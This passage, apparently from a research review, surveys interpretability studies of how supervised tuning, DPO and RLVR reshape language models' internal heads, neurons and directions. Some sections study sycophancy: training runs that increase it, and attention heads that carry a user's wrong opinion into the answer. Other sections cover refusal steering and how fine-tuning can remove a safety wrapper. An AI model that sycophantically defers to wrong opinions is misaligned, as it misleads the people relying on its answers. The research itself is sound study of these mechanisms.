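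Yang and colleagues also found such heads in the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They were in largely the same places and had comparable causal effects, but for most tasks there were fewer of them. A head counts if a task word is among its top ten words on at least 10% of prompts, so tuning could raise the number just by strengthening heads that were just below that threshold, without creating a new kind of head.

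Much less is shared when a task representation is defined as a function vector, which is the sum of the average outputs of the few attention heads that do most to produce correct answers on a task. Adding this vector to a model's activations can make the model perform the task even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from instructions and from examples for about 50 simple tasks. The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples had only 7 heads in common in Llama-3.2-3B and 4 in Llama-3.1-8B.

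Those numbers were identical in the base and tuned versions, and tuning did not make the shared heads respond more alike to instructions and examples. By this measure, instruction tuning did not merge the two ways of specifying a task. But it did bring the heads used only for instructions and those used only for examples to almost the same depth. In the base models, the instruction-only heads were several layers later on average.

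Function vectors from instructions were also more effective in tuned models. In OLMo-2-7B their effect grew after SFT and again after DPO, but the final reinforcement learning stage added little. Davidson and colleagues suggest that post-training creates another mechanism for inferring a task. But when they added vectors from tuned models to the corresponding base models, three of the base models performed nearly as well as their tuned versions did with the same kind of vector. The two Llama-3.2 models showed little benefit or a slight loss. In the three successful cases, the base model's later layers could already use the vector, so tuning seems to have mainly improved how the model produces it from an instruction.

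The two studies report different amounts of sharing (73% versus 4 to 7 heads out of 20) because they define the relevant heads differently. Yang and colleagues selected heads that identify the task, while Davidson and colleagues selected heads by their effect on the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Yang and colleagues found hardly any overlap between their heads and the main function-vector heads. A model can evidently hold one task representation that is shared across wordings and another that depends on the wording.

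### Neurons that serve one task or many

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied neurons in six tuned models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, much larger than the models usually used in this research. They used 46 tasks in four domains: language and formal, social and physical reasoning. They paired each problem with a slightly altered version that had a different answer, such as a sum with one number changed. They used these pairs to estimate how much each neuron contributed to each task, then kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task.

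Two tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, and two tasks in different domains shared 3.0%. Random selections from the whole model would share about 0.1% at most, so even tasks in different domains have many more neurons in common than expected by chance. To test the neurons' causal role, Han and colleagues replaced the neurons' activations with values from the twin problem. This reduced accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains. The neurons for the four domains mostly lay in the same middle and late layers, so a score for a whole layer could easily have missed the division between domains.

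The result shows that tuned models have partly task-specific neurons, but not that tuning produced them. Han and colleagues attribute the division to learning to predict text, yet all six models were instruction-tuned. Their only untuned comparison was GPT-2, which separated language from the rest but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another. GPT-2 is also much smaller and can't do most of the reasoning tasks, so the comparison can't show whether tuning made the difference.

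The amount of sharing depends on the model and on how finely a study divides tasks. In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026), different tasks shared at least 5% of the most influential neurons in Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-4-E4B, but in GPT-OSS-20B one commonsense task shared almost none with the others. *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts* (2025) finds strong neuron overlap among instructions of the same type, such as code or summarization, and some general neurons that respond to several types.

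*Weight Patching* (2026) examined finer distinctions, between six kinds of formatting and wording constraints from IFEval, in Llama models with 8 and 13 billion parameters. The models processed the constraints in a similar sequence of stages, but very few of the most important attention heads and neurons were the same for most constraints.

Direct comparisons of neurons before and after tuning are scarcer. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) selected the 200 leading neurons for a task in a base model and again in its instruct version:

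| Neurons in common, out of 200 | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Naming capital cities | 29 | 58 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 39 | 24 |

Most of the leading neurons in both checkpoints were in the last few layers, and the paper concludes that tuning keeps this pattern but replaces individual neurons. "Replaces" is too strong, because chance would give fewer than two matches even within the last three layers, and a neuron that slips from rank 190 to rank 210 counts as lost although its role has hardly changed. Without a comparison between two tuning runs, it is unclear how much of the turnover is noise. Still, based on these figures, a list of task-specific neurons from a tuned model is a poor guide to the base model's neurons.

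Sharing components between tasks can be a disadvantage. Li, Sen and colleagues fine-tuned models on one task and tested them on a very different one. Performance on the second task usually fell, and across 24 pairs of tasks it fell further when the two relied on more of the same components. When they froze the shared components and trained the rest, the models recovered part of the lost performance. Broad instruction tuning trains on many tasks at once, so updates that damage another task in the mixture also raise the training loss. That could favour components that work for both tasks, or push the tasks onto separate ones. The experiment doesn't show which happens, because it trained each model on a single task.

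### Codes shared across languages

Languages offer a cleaner test of sharing, because the same operation can appear in different words. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) studied how models make verbs agree with their subjects, as in Spanish "yo hablo" and "tú hablas". For each language, they patched each attention head in turn between prompts with different subjects and measured how far this restored the original verb form. Between languages that conjugate verbs, the effects of each head had an average correlation of 0.59, which means that many of the same heads handle agreement in different languages.

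Gidi and colleagues compared five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that tuning changed the correlations modestly and in no consistent direction. In a 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOM model, similarity tended to rise between steps 1,000 and 300,000 of pretraining. Most of this sharing therefore developed in pretraining. However, instruction tuning rarely targets verb agreement, so these results may not hold for the behaviours that tuning is meant to change.

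*Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) tested how closely a model's activations for a sentence match those for its translation. Fine-tuning on a task that involves labelling parts of a user's request did not change this match, even when the training data were in several languages rather than only English.

Training meant to align a model's performance across languages can make its neurons more shared. *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025) counted how many of ten languages each neuron served before and after such training. The number of neurons serving a single language fell, while the numbers serving several languages and all ten rose. Ordinary task tuning doesn't necessarily reward this sharing.

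### Early, middle and late layers

Most of what tasks share in early layers was probably there before tuning. The clearest thing tuning adds to these layers is the ability to read the chat format, which every chat task can use. This makes early layers somewhat more shared in function, for a reason unrelated to the low CKA scores in *Layer by Layer*.

Instruction tuning can make middle-layer representations more shared across wordings of the same task while separating different tasks more clearly. After tuning, more attention heads produce outputs that identify the task, and many do so whether the task is given through instructions or examples, which makes the representation more robust to wording. The same heads produce different outputs for different tasks.

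Late layers usually differ most from the base model after tuning, and in Llama 2 7B they separated types of task more sharply. Some of the change in these layers carried over to unseen tasks. Whether tuning makes their individual neurons more task-specific is still open. OLMo-2-32B would be a good model for testing this, because Han and colleagues have already mapped its neurons after tuning and its developers have released the base and SFT checkpoints. Repeating the neuron replacements in both checkpoints, on problems that both can solve in the same plain-text format, would show whether damaging performance in one domain harms the others less after tuning.

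## How preference training and reinforcement learning differ from supervised tuning

In the pipelines that Qi and colleagues studied, SFT accounts for nearly all of the weight change. DPO and RLVR can still alter a model's activations, and may do so differently from SFT.

### Effective rank through the three stages

Li and colleagues followed Llama-3.1-8B through the Tülu 3.1 recipe, which applies SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order. At several checkpoints, they computed RankMe, the measure of effective rank described earlier, from the last layer's activations at the last token of each text. RankMe rose throughout SFT and DPO, then fell throughout RLVR.

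They explain each stage differently. For SFT, they suggest that the model uses more dimensions because it is memorizing particular instructions and responses. To test this, they tuned checkpoints from different points in OLMo-2-1B's pretraining on the same conversations. Checkpoints with more pretraining fitted these conversations better but did no better, or slightly worse, on conversations from another dataset. Longer pretraining therefore made the tuned model more dependent on its tuning data. But pretraining changes much more than effective rank, so the experiment doesn't show that a rise in rank during SFT reflects memorization.

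For DPO, their explanation starts from the form of the loss. In the notation used earlier, g(y) is the logarithm of how much more likely a response y has become since training began, y_w is the preferred response and y_l the other one. The quantity inside the logarithm of the DPO loss can be rewritten as

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,[g(y_w)-g(y_l)]\big)=\frac{e^{\beta g(y_w)}}{e^{\beta g(y_w)}+e^{\beta g(y_l)}}$$

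The right-hand side is the probability of picking the preferred response over the other if each response has a score of βg(y). In the earlier example, β was 0.1, the preferred response's probability had doubled, and the other's had halved. The fraction is then 1.07/(1.07 + 0.93), or 0.535, and its negative logarithm is the loss of 0.63.

DPO's loss has the same form as the contrastive losses used to train image models. Those losses train a model to distinguish another view of the same picture (the positive example) from different pictures (the negative examples). DPO uses a single negative example. Image models tend to gain effective rank during contrastive training as they learn more properties that distinguish pictures, and Li and colleagues think DPO raises the rank for a similar reason.

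The analogy is loose because a contrastive image loss pushes apart the activations for different pictures, while DPO compares the probabilities of two responses to the same prompt. DPO's loss doesn't directly push apart the activations for different prompts. SFT also raised the rank without any negative examples, so a contrastive loss isn't needed to raise it.

Li and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) concentrates the variance of a model's representations in directions that help the model earn rewards. This would strengthen some of its existing ways of solving problems and weaken others.

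### Sixteen attempts and 256 attempts

They looked for this loss of variety in the model's answers to AMC-23, a set of competition math problems, using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model did better than the DPO checkpoint it started from when both had 16 attempts per problem, but worse when both had 256.

For example, suppose one model has a 1% chance of solving any given problem on each attempt, while another always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. With 16 attempts per problem, the first model solves about 15% of the problems and the second solves 60%. With 256 attempts, the first solves about 92% and the second still solves 60%.

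The result fits the idea that RLVR makes a model's answers less varied, but the link between answer variety and effective rank is indirect. Pass@k depends on how much a model's answers to one problem vary, whereas RankMe measures how much its activations vary across texts, so a model could lose one kind of variety and keep the other. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational. A causal test would have to change the effective rank directly and measure the effect on pass@256.

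### What a higher rank can't show

The pattern comes from one recipe applied to one 8-billion-parameter model, so a different order of stages or a longer RL stage might change it. It also describes only the last layer. Li and colleagues justify this choice by showing that intermediate layers went through the same phases during pretraining. But post-training often changes late layers most, so the last layer may not be typical of the others during post-training.

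Another of their experiments shows that the directions with the most variance needn't be the most useful. When they deleted the ten highest-variance directions from OLMo-2-7B's activations, its accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell only from 97.0% to 96.6%. When they kept only those ten, accuracy fell to 15.5%. RankMe depends on how the variance is divided among all directions, so a change in the highest-variance ones could alter it substantially without much effect on this task.

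A higher rank also doesn't mean that codes have become more task-specific. If tuning adds an axis of variation, RankMe rises by the same amount whether that axis matters for almost every task or only one. The fall in rank during RLVR is equally ambiguous, because the model could have lost shared codes, task-specific codes or unused variation.

### Comparing the methods from the same starting point

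In the Tülu recipe, DPO always follows SFT, so some of the differences between the two stages could come from their order. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, trained Llama-3.1-8B with SFT alone, DPO alone, or SFT followed by DPO. The runs aimed to increase or decrease either sycophancy or the tendency to get stuck repeating the same text.

For each behaviour, they selected a small set of MLP neurons that predicted it and found the main axes along which those neurons' activations varied. They then measured the overlap between the axes from before training and those from after it, as the average squared cosine of the angles between the two sets. An overlap of 1 means the two sets span the same space.

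| Overlap with the base model | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| More repetition | 0.693 | 0.960 | 0.598 |
| Less repetition | 0.711 | 0.920 | 0.604 |
| More sycophancy | 0.773 | 0.938 | 0.721 |
| Less sycophancy | 0.804 | 0.939 | 0.605 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that SFT tends to rewrite a behaviour's representation, while DPO mostly changes how the model uses the existing one. When DPO followed SFT, the overlap with the base model fell further in all four cases.

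However, DPO alone hardly changed the behaviours. On one of the two sycophancy scores, the SFT runs ended at 0.886 when trained for more sycophancy and 0.442 when trained for less. The DPO runs ended at 0.370 and 0.342. Training that barely changes a behaviour would probably leave its representation mostly intact, whatever the method. A fairer test would compare SFT and DPO checkpoints whose behaviour had changed by the same amount.

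Studies of RLVR had similar results. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports that SFT produced many features almost unique to the tuned model, while RL produced few. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) reports that RLVR preserved the meaning of individual coordinates much better than SFT did, and that clear drift appeared only after prolonged RLVR.

Part of the difference may come from how strongly training keeps a model close to its starting point. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) examined directions in a model's activations that represent concepts related to alignment. SFT shifted several of these directions and brought the groups of activations they separate closer together, while RLVR largely preserved them. Adding a penalty to the SFT loss for moving the output probabilities away from the original model's gave results between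 those of ordinary SFT and RLVR, and a stronger penalty moved the groups back towards their original distances.

### How DPO reduced toxicity in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, made an influential early attempt to trace what DPO does inside a model. They used GPT-2 medium, a model of 355 million parameters from 2019. Their analysis treats an MLP's output as a sum over its neurons:

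$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i m_i v_i,\qquad m_i=\mathrm{GELU}(x\cdot k_i)$$

Here x is the activation that enters the MLP. The vector k_i determines which inputs activate neuron i, m_i is how strongly the neuron activates, and v_i is the vector it adds to the running sum. The function GELU leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and turns negative inputs into negative numbers close to zero.

Researchers trained a probe to distinguish toxic comments from others and found neurons whose output vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. Many of these vectors made insults or swear words more likely. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the model's average toxicity score was 0.453. Subtracting one of these vectors from the model's last-layer activations lowered the score to 0.305, so these vectors affect what the model writes.

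DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations lowered the toxicity score to 0.208 but hardly changed the toxic output vectors. These vectors, like the model's other weights, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their original values. The toxic neurons became less active because activations earlier in the network had all moved in a similar direction, away from the region that triggers these neurons. Lee and colleagues call this movement an offset. When they made the toxic neurons easier to trigger, the old behaviour returned.

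The offset came from tiny changes to many neurons in earlier layers. Most of these neurons' output vectors moved in the opposite direction to the offset, but they still added to it because most neurons are inactive on any given input, and GELU gives inactive neurons a slightly negative activation. If an output vector changes by −d and the neuron's activation is −0.1, its contribution to the running sum changes by +0.1d. Thousands of such contributions add up to the offset.

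Lee and colleagues suggest that the changes are so small and widespread because DPO penalizes moving far from the original model. They didn't test this by varying the penalty.

### What larger models confirm and correct

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis in GPT-2 medium and three newer models. They confirmed that DPO barely changes the neurons' output vectors and spreads its effect across the network, but found that the reduced activation of toxic neurons explains only a small part of the fall in toxicity.

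They used activation patching between models. In the original model, they set the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity to their average activations after DPO, and left everything else alone. They also tried subtracting the toxicity probe's direction from the last layer. The toxicity scores were:

| Model | Original | DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Toxicity direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
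| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.310 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.335 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.350 |

The toxic neurons account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 but only about 3% in Llama. The original explanation was based on GPT-2, the model it fits best, and is incomplete even there. In these models, the offset seems to reduce toxicity mainly by affecting the output directly and by changing other neurons.

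Yang and colleagues attribute most of DPO's effect to four groups of neurons. They took every neuron whose contribution along the toxicity direction fell after DPO, then grouped them by whether their output vector pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether their activation was positive or negative before DPO. Patching all four groups matched or exceeded DPO's effect in GPT-2 and Mistral and came close in the other two models.

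These four groups are better understood as a way of sorting neurons than as separate mechanisms, because every neuron that helped reduce toxicity must fall into one of them. In Llama, they contain about 240,000 neurons, just over half of the total, divided almost equally among the four. The other neurons moved in the unhelpful direction, so leaving them out makes it easier to match DPO's effect. The patching result supports a distributed effect but doesn't show that DPO created four specialized groups.

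### Whether DPO amounts to a steering vector

If DPO moves activations by a similar offset on every prompt, its effect might resemble steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations while it runs. Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, argue for this view. A model gives each token a score equal to the dot product of the final activation h with that token's output vector e. For two possible next tokens a and b, this means

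$$\log p(a)-\log p(b)=h\cdot(e_a-e_b)$$

The easiest way to favour a over b is therefore to move h in the direction e_a − e_b.

One study compared Llama-2-7B before and after DPO and averaged the change in the final activation over many prompts. The changes for individual prompts mostly had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96 with this average. At 0.94, about 88% of a change's squared length lies along the average direction. Adding a vector along this direction made the original model behave more like the DPO version, and subtracting it from the DPO version almost restored the original behaviour.

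The equation doesn't explain why the direction should be the same for every prompt. *MetaSteer* (2026) points out that the equation holds for a single choice between two tokens after the same text. A preference for "Sorry" over "Sure" gives a different direction from a preference for "Paris" over "Rome". DPO compares whole responses, and once two responses differ, their later tokens also follow different text. Using the equation to infer one common direction is therefore an approximation that needs experimental evidence.

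Raina and colleagues provide some evidence, but they appear to have measured activations at the end of each prompt, just before the model responds. Their starting model had no instruction tuning, so much of the change common to the prompts could be a general move towards answering like an assistant. They also describe the steering vector in some places as the average change in activation and in others as a difference between tokens' output vectors, and these can differ. Their broader conclusion, that DPO teaches models how to behave but not what to believe, doesn't follow from a simple change in the last layer, because many different changes in earlier layers could produce it.

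Other results suggest that one direction captures much, but not all, of DPO's effect. In the toxicity experiments, subtracting one direction achieved between 50% and 94% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, although a better choice of direction might have achieved more. *Low Stable-Rank Structure in LoRA-DPO Adapters on Pythia 70M–1B* examined DPO's weight updates in small models and found an average stable rank of 3.6. Stable rank is the squared size of the whole update divided by the squared size of its strongest component, so the strongest component accounted for roughly 28% of the update's squared size.

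Steering can also reproduce effects of SFT. Gupta and colleagues calculated how SFT had changed Llama-3.1-8B's average activation on multiple-choice questions and added that change to the base model's activations. The base model then followed misleading cues on 87% to 88% of prompts, up from 18%, while a random vector of similar length had no effect. Adding the average change on ordinary, non-multiple-choice prompts raised cue-following only to 28%, even though that vector had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with the first. A steering vector that works for one kind of prompt may be a poor summary of what training changed in general, and similar vectors can have very different effects.

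The steering account also seems to conflict with the rise in effective rank during DPO. Raina and colleagues report that the variety of activations fell sharply in the upper layers, whereas Li and colleagues found a rise in the last layer. The two groups used different models and data, and only Li and colleagues applied DPO after SFT. The calculation could also matter. Adding the same vector to every activation doesn't change RankMe, because the calculation first subtracts the mean. Without that step, adding 5 to the first coordinate in the earlier four-point example would lower the result from 1.65 to 1.16, even though the points would be just as varied. A fixed steering vector therefore can't explain the rise that Li and colleagues measured, so DPO must also have changed how activations differ between texts.

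### Narrow behaviour and internal codes

The studies of toxicity and steering mostly test models on prompts like those used in training, but developers want training to affect behaviour well beyond such prompts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's Claude models often change their behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is useful evidence about models much larger than those in most of the experiments above.

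The training data partly determines how narrow the effect is. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that training a model on ethical dilemmas similar to a test of misaligned behaviour improved its score on that test but not on separate audits. Training on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act, generalised to different situations.

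If training changes a model's behaviour only in situations like those in training, the model may have learned task-specific representations, or it may have a shared representation that it activates only in those situations. For example, a model might have one representation of "this would deceive the user" that works in any setting, but have learned to activate it only in conversations about business ethics.

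An internal change that is the same in every situation can still seem, from the model's outputs, to affect only some situations. Suppose training adds 2 to the log-odds of a good response everywhere. The rate of good responses would rise from 30% to 76% in one situation but only from 1% to 7% in another, where a small test might miss the improvement.

Researchers could distinguish these cases by finding a direction that controls the behaviour in the training situations and measuring it in new ones. If the direction is inactive in the new situations but adding it produces the good behaviour, the representation is shared and the model fails to activate it. If it is already active but the behaviour doesn't improve, something else probably outweighs it. If it is inactive and adding it has no effect, the representation is more likely to be task-specific, although adding the direction at a different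 strength or layer might still have worked.

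## Which directions, attention heads and neurons carry over from the base model

A base model can already recall facts, keep track of objects in a text and respond to opinions in a prompt. Researchers have tested some of the directions, attention heads and neurons behind these abilities before and after tuning, mostly in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Many keep the same role after tuning, but their influence on the output can grow or shrink.

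### Where the model holds facts

Du and colleagues located facts in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with activation patching. They paired statements that differ only in their subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", and had the model label each one TRUE or FALSE. They then patched activations from the true statement into the run on the false one, one token and one layer at a time, and measured how far the answer moved towards TRUE. This gave them a map for each checkpoint, with a score for every combination of layer and token.

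The high scores were at the subject, the object and the last token in both the base and tuned models. Across seven sets of statements, the maps for the base and Instruct versions of Llama correlated at 0.98 or more. One of the sets came from the data used to tune the SFT model, and its correlations were just as high. The only clear exception was the SFT version of Mistral on negated statements about Spanish words, where the correlation was −0.08. That model tended to label even false statements TRUE, so patching could reveal little.

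The design of the experiment explains part of this agreement. Tokens before the subject are identical in the two statements, so patching them has no effect in any model. In the earliest layers only the subject's activations differ, and at the end of the network only the last token can affect the answer. Du and colleagues also set every score in the lower half of the range to zero, which hides small differences. Even so, some individual scores differed by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two unrelated models might also produce similar maps. Comparing Llama with Mistral on the same statements would show how much of the agreement comes from sharing a base model.

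Patching between checkpoints is a stricter test. As described earlier, the base model's activations nearly always worked in the tuned model, but the tuned model's activations often failed in the base model. The failures could reflect new representations of knowledge or the same information in a different form. Researchers could test this by learning a map from the tuned model's coordinates to the base model's, then repeating the patching with converted activations. If the converted activations worked, a change of form would be the more likely explanation.

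### The truth direction

The evidence that the truth direction carries over is stronger because it includes a causal test. Du and colleagues first compared the base model's probe with each tuned model's own probe on six datasets, with topics ranging from Spanish vocabulary to chemical symbols. On the Instruct version of Llama, the two probes' accuracies were always within 4 percentage points of each other. For Mistral, the largest gap was 4.7 points. The base model's probe was slightly better in eight of the twelve comparisons on tuned Llama models, so the gaps don't suggest a loss of information.

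Each probe was trained on five of the datasets and tested on the sixth, so the direction is shared across topics as well as between checkpoints. It works better for some topics than others, and accuracy in the Llama models was only 77% to 82% on a varied set of scientific facts.

For the causal test, Du and colleagues added the direction to the model's activations to make it label false statements TRUE. If D is the average probability of TRUE minus the average probability of FALSE, they measured

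$$\text{effect}=\frac{D_{\text{after}}-D_{\text{before}}}{1-D_{\text{before}}}$$

An effect of 0 means no change, and an effect of 1 means the model now assigns all the probability to TRUE. For example, moving D from −0.8 to 0.82 is an effect of 0.9. A matching formula measures how far the model's answers to true statements shift towards FALSE.

In Llama's Instruct version, the model's own direction had effects of 0.62 to 0.88 across datasets, and the base model's direction had effects of 0.66 to 0.90. The two never differed by more than 0.04 on the same dataset. The tuned model's later layers therefore respond about as strongly to the base model's direction as to its own, which a probe alone couldn't show. This makes it practical to develop a truth probe on a base model and use it on the tuned one, at least for short factual statements like these.

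### The refusal direction

Du and colleagues also computed a refusal direction for each checkpoint, from the difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests. The base model's direction had a very low cosine similarity with the directions of both tuned models. They then added each direction to a model's activations on 100 harmless prompts and counted the responses that began with a refusal:

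| Direction added | Base model | SFT model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Base model's | 59% | 85% | 8% |
| SFT model's | not reported | 100% | 98% |
| Instruct model's | not reported | not reported | 100% |

They conclude that the base model's refusal direction has limited use in tuned models. The 8% in the Instruct model supports this, but the 85% in the SFT model doesn't. The direction was more effective in the SFT model than in the base model itself.

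A vector can have a strong effect even if its cosine similarity to the model's own refusal direction is low. At a cosine of 0.2, adding the vector still moves the activations along that direction by a fifth of the vector's length. The base model's vector may have had little effect on the Instruct model because it was too short. Du and colleagues added each vector at its original length, and a base model that separates the two kinds of request less clearly would produce a shorter vector. Testing several lengths would show whether the base model's direction has no effect on the Instruct model or only works with a longer vector.

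The figures also can't show that a stage after SFT changed the direction, because the SFT model is the Allen Institute's Tülu 3 checkpoint and Meta trained the Instruct model separately from the same base model. That makes the 98% more interesting, since a direction from one developer's tuning worked almost perfectly in another developer's model. Both models may have developed the same structure from the base model, or similar training data may have led to similar results. Studying a single direction can't distinguish these explanations or show whether the direction combines several distinct refusal features. Researchers can look for such features with trained dictionaries.

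### Confidence and entropy neurons

Instruct models also tend to be overconfident in their next-token predictions compared with base models. Du and colleagues asked whether this could be due to entropy neurons, which are neurons in the last MLP that change the model's confidence without changing which token it ranks first.

They can do this because the model rescales the final activation to a standard length before computing a score for each token. Suppose the activation has length 3 and an entropy neuron adds a perpendicular component of length 4 that has no direct effect on the scores. The total length is now 5, so after rescaling, the original part is three fifths as long as it would have been without the neuron, and all differences between scores shrink by the same factor. If there were only two possible tokens, a score difference of 2 would fall to 1.2, and the leading token's probability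 would drop from 88% to 77%.

To find such neurons, Du and colleagues took the quarter of the last layer's neurons with the largest output vectors. For each one, with output vector w, they calculated

$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(w)=\mathrm{Var}_t\!\left(\frac{e_t\cdot w}{\lVert e_t\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}\right)$$

where e_t is the output vector for token t and the variance runs over the whole vocabulary. A value near zero means that the neuron raises or lowers all tokens' scores almost equally, so it has little direct effect on their probabilities. The ten neurons with the lowest values counted as entropy neurons.

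The base and tuned models had mostly the same entropy neurons, with similar output weights. Du and colleagues conclude that these neurons can't explain the difference in confidence between the models. That conclusion is too strong, because their test measured only weights, not how active the neurons were. In the toxicity experiments discussed earlier, DPO left neurons' output vectors almost unchanged but made the neurons less active. The same could happen to entropy neurons. A proper test would set their activations in the tuned model to the base model's values and check whether the tuned model's confidence changed.

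### A circuit that grows

Prakash and colleagues followed a whole circuit from the base model into tuned models, using the prompts about boxes described earlier. A prompt might begin "The apple is in box F, the computer is in box Q" and end "Box F contains the". They found that 72 of Llama-7B's 1,024 attention heads account for its accuracy on this task.

The heads work in four groups. The first gathers information at the first mention of box F. The second moves it to the mention of box F in the question, and the third moves it to the last token. The fourth uses this information to attend to "apple" and copy it into the answer. The heads pass along the position of the right item in the list, rather than the name of the box or the object.

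Prakash and colleagues then kept the same 72 heads in three tuned versions of the model and replaced the outputs of all other heads with their averages:

| Model | Training data | All heads | Original 72 heads only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none (base model) | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic (LoRA) | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic (full tuning) | 82% | 72% |

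Random sets of the same number of heads reached at most 1%. The original circuit therefore still worked after all three kinds of tuning, and after training on arithmetic it was more accurate than the entire base model.

However, when Prakash and colleagues searched for the circuit again in the two arithmetic models, they found 175 heads, including nearly all of the original ones. They conclude that tuning enhances existing mechanisms rather than fundamentally changing them. But the original heads account for only 6 or 7 of the 16 points of accuracy that these models gained, and the rest depended on heads outside the base model's circuit. As mentioned earlier, copying the outputs of one group of heads into the base model raised its accuracy to the tuned models' level, but those outputs may already contain what the additional heads contributed at earlier layers.

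It is unclear whether the additional heads had a new function. Some may have performed the same function in the base model but too weakly to be included, since the search dropped any head that contributed less than 1% to the circuit's performance. Measuring each additional head's effect in both checkpoints, even where it falls below 1%, would help show whether the head gained a new function or became stronger at an existing one.

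### Thin wrappers

Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds a minimal transformation on top of them, which they call a wrapper. For example, a model that can add numbers might learn to reply "I don't know" whenever a question contains a plus sign. It would appear to have lost the ability to add, even though its circuit for addition was intact.

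Part of Jain and colleagues' evidence is that the model began using an apparently lost capability again after only a few steps of further training on a task that needed it. A model that had really lost the capability would presumably have needed much longer to relearn it. They warn that tuning a model for an unrelated purpose could also unintentionally remove a wrapper added for safety.

Prakash and colleagues note that this work used controlled experiments on artificial transformers, whereas theirs used established language models. Artificial models make it easier to know which capabilities exist before tuning, but they don't show how often ordinary post-training produces a wrapper. The arithmetic models don't fit the wrapper description well, because their tuning improved a circuit and brought in about a hundred more heads. Vicuna fits better, because its tuning on conversations left the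 circuit and its accuracy almost unchanged. A tuned model could contain both kinds of change.

### Heads that carry a user's opinion

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* reports that the attention heads carrying a user's opinion became stronger with tuning, while those that retrieve the answer hardly changed. It uses science questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers correctly until the prompt includes a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the answer is (B)".

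Patching between prompts with and without the opinion could identify either kind of head. To tell them apart, the study added a prompt in which the correct option and a wrong option swap letters, so the model answers with a different letter even though the prompt contains no opinion.

Patching the last token's activation had almost no effect before layer 17 with swapped letters, but it began to have an effect around layer 12 with a stated opinion. The opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before the model retrieves an answer. A few early heads account for most of this transfer. The study used only questions on which the opinion had changed the answer, so the share of sycophantic answers started at 100%. Replacing the outputs of the four strongest heads with their values from the prompt without an opinion reduced it to 13.5%.

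The early heads respond to different ways of proposing an answer, not only to a letter. Eight of the ten strongest were the same when the questions had no answer options, and also when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, for example as "the lightest and most abundant element". But not every kind of social pressure involves the same heads. When the user only expressed doubt and asked "Are you sure?", just four of the ten were the same, and other heads suppressed the model's original answer.

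Repeating the patching in the base model gave these results:

| Comparison of base and Instruct versions | Early heads (opinion) | Late heads (answer retrieval) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between heads' effects | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Slope (Instruct effect against base effect) | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| Heads in the top ten of both | 7 | 9 |
| Average effect of the ten strongest, base | 0.051 | 0.117 |
| Average effect of the ten strongest, Instruct | 0.116 | 0.118 |

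Choosing the ten strongest heads after tuning exaggerates the growth of the early ones, but we can check that growth with the first two rows, which use all the heads. Dividing the regression slope by the correlation gives the ratio of the standard deviation after tuning to the one before. For the early heads, that ratio is 1.33/0.68, or about 2, so the spread of their effects also roughly doubled. For the late heads, it is about 1.05.

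It is less certain that the early heads themselves became stronger, because the study expresses each head's effect as a fraction:

$$\text{effect}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}}-\Delta_{\text{opinion}}}$$

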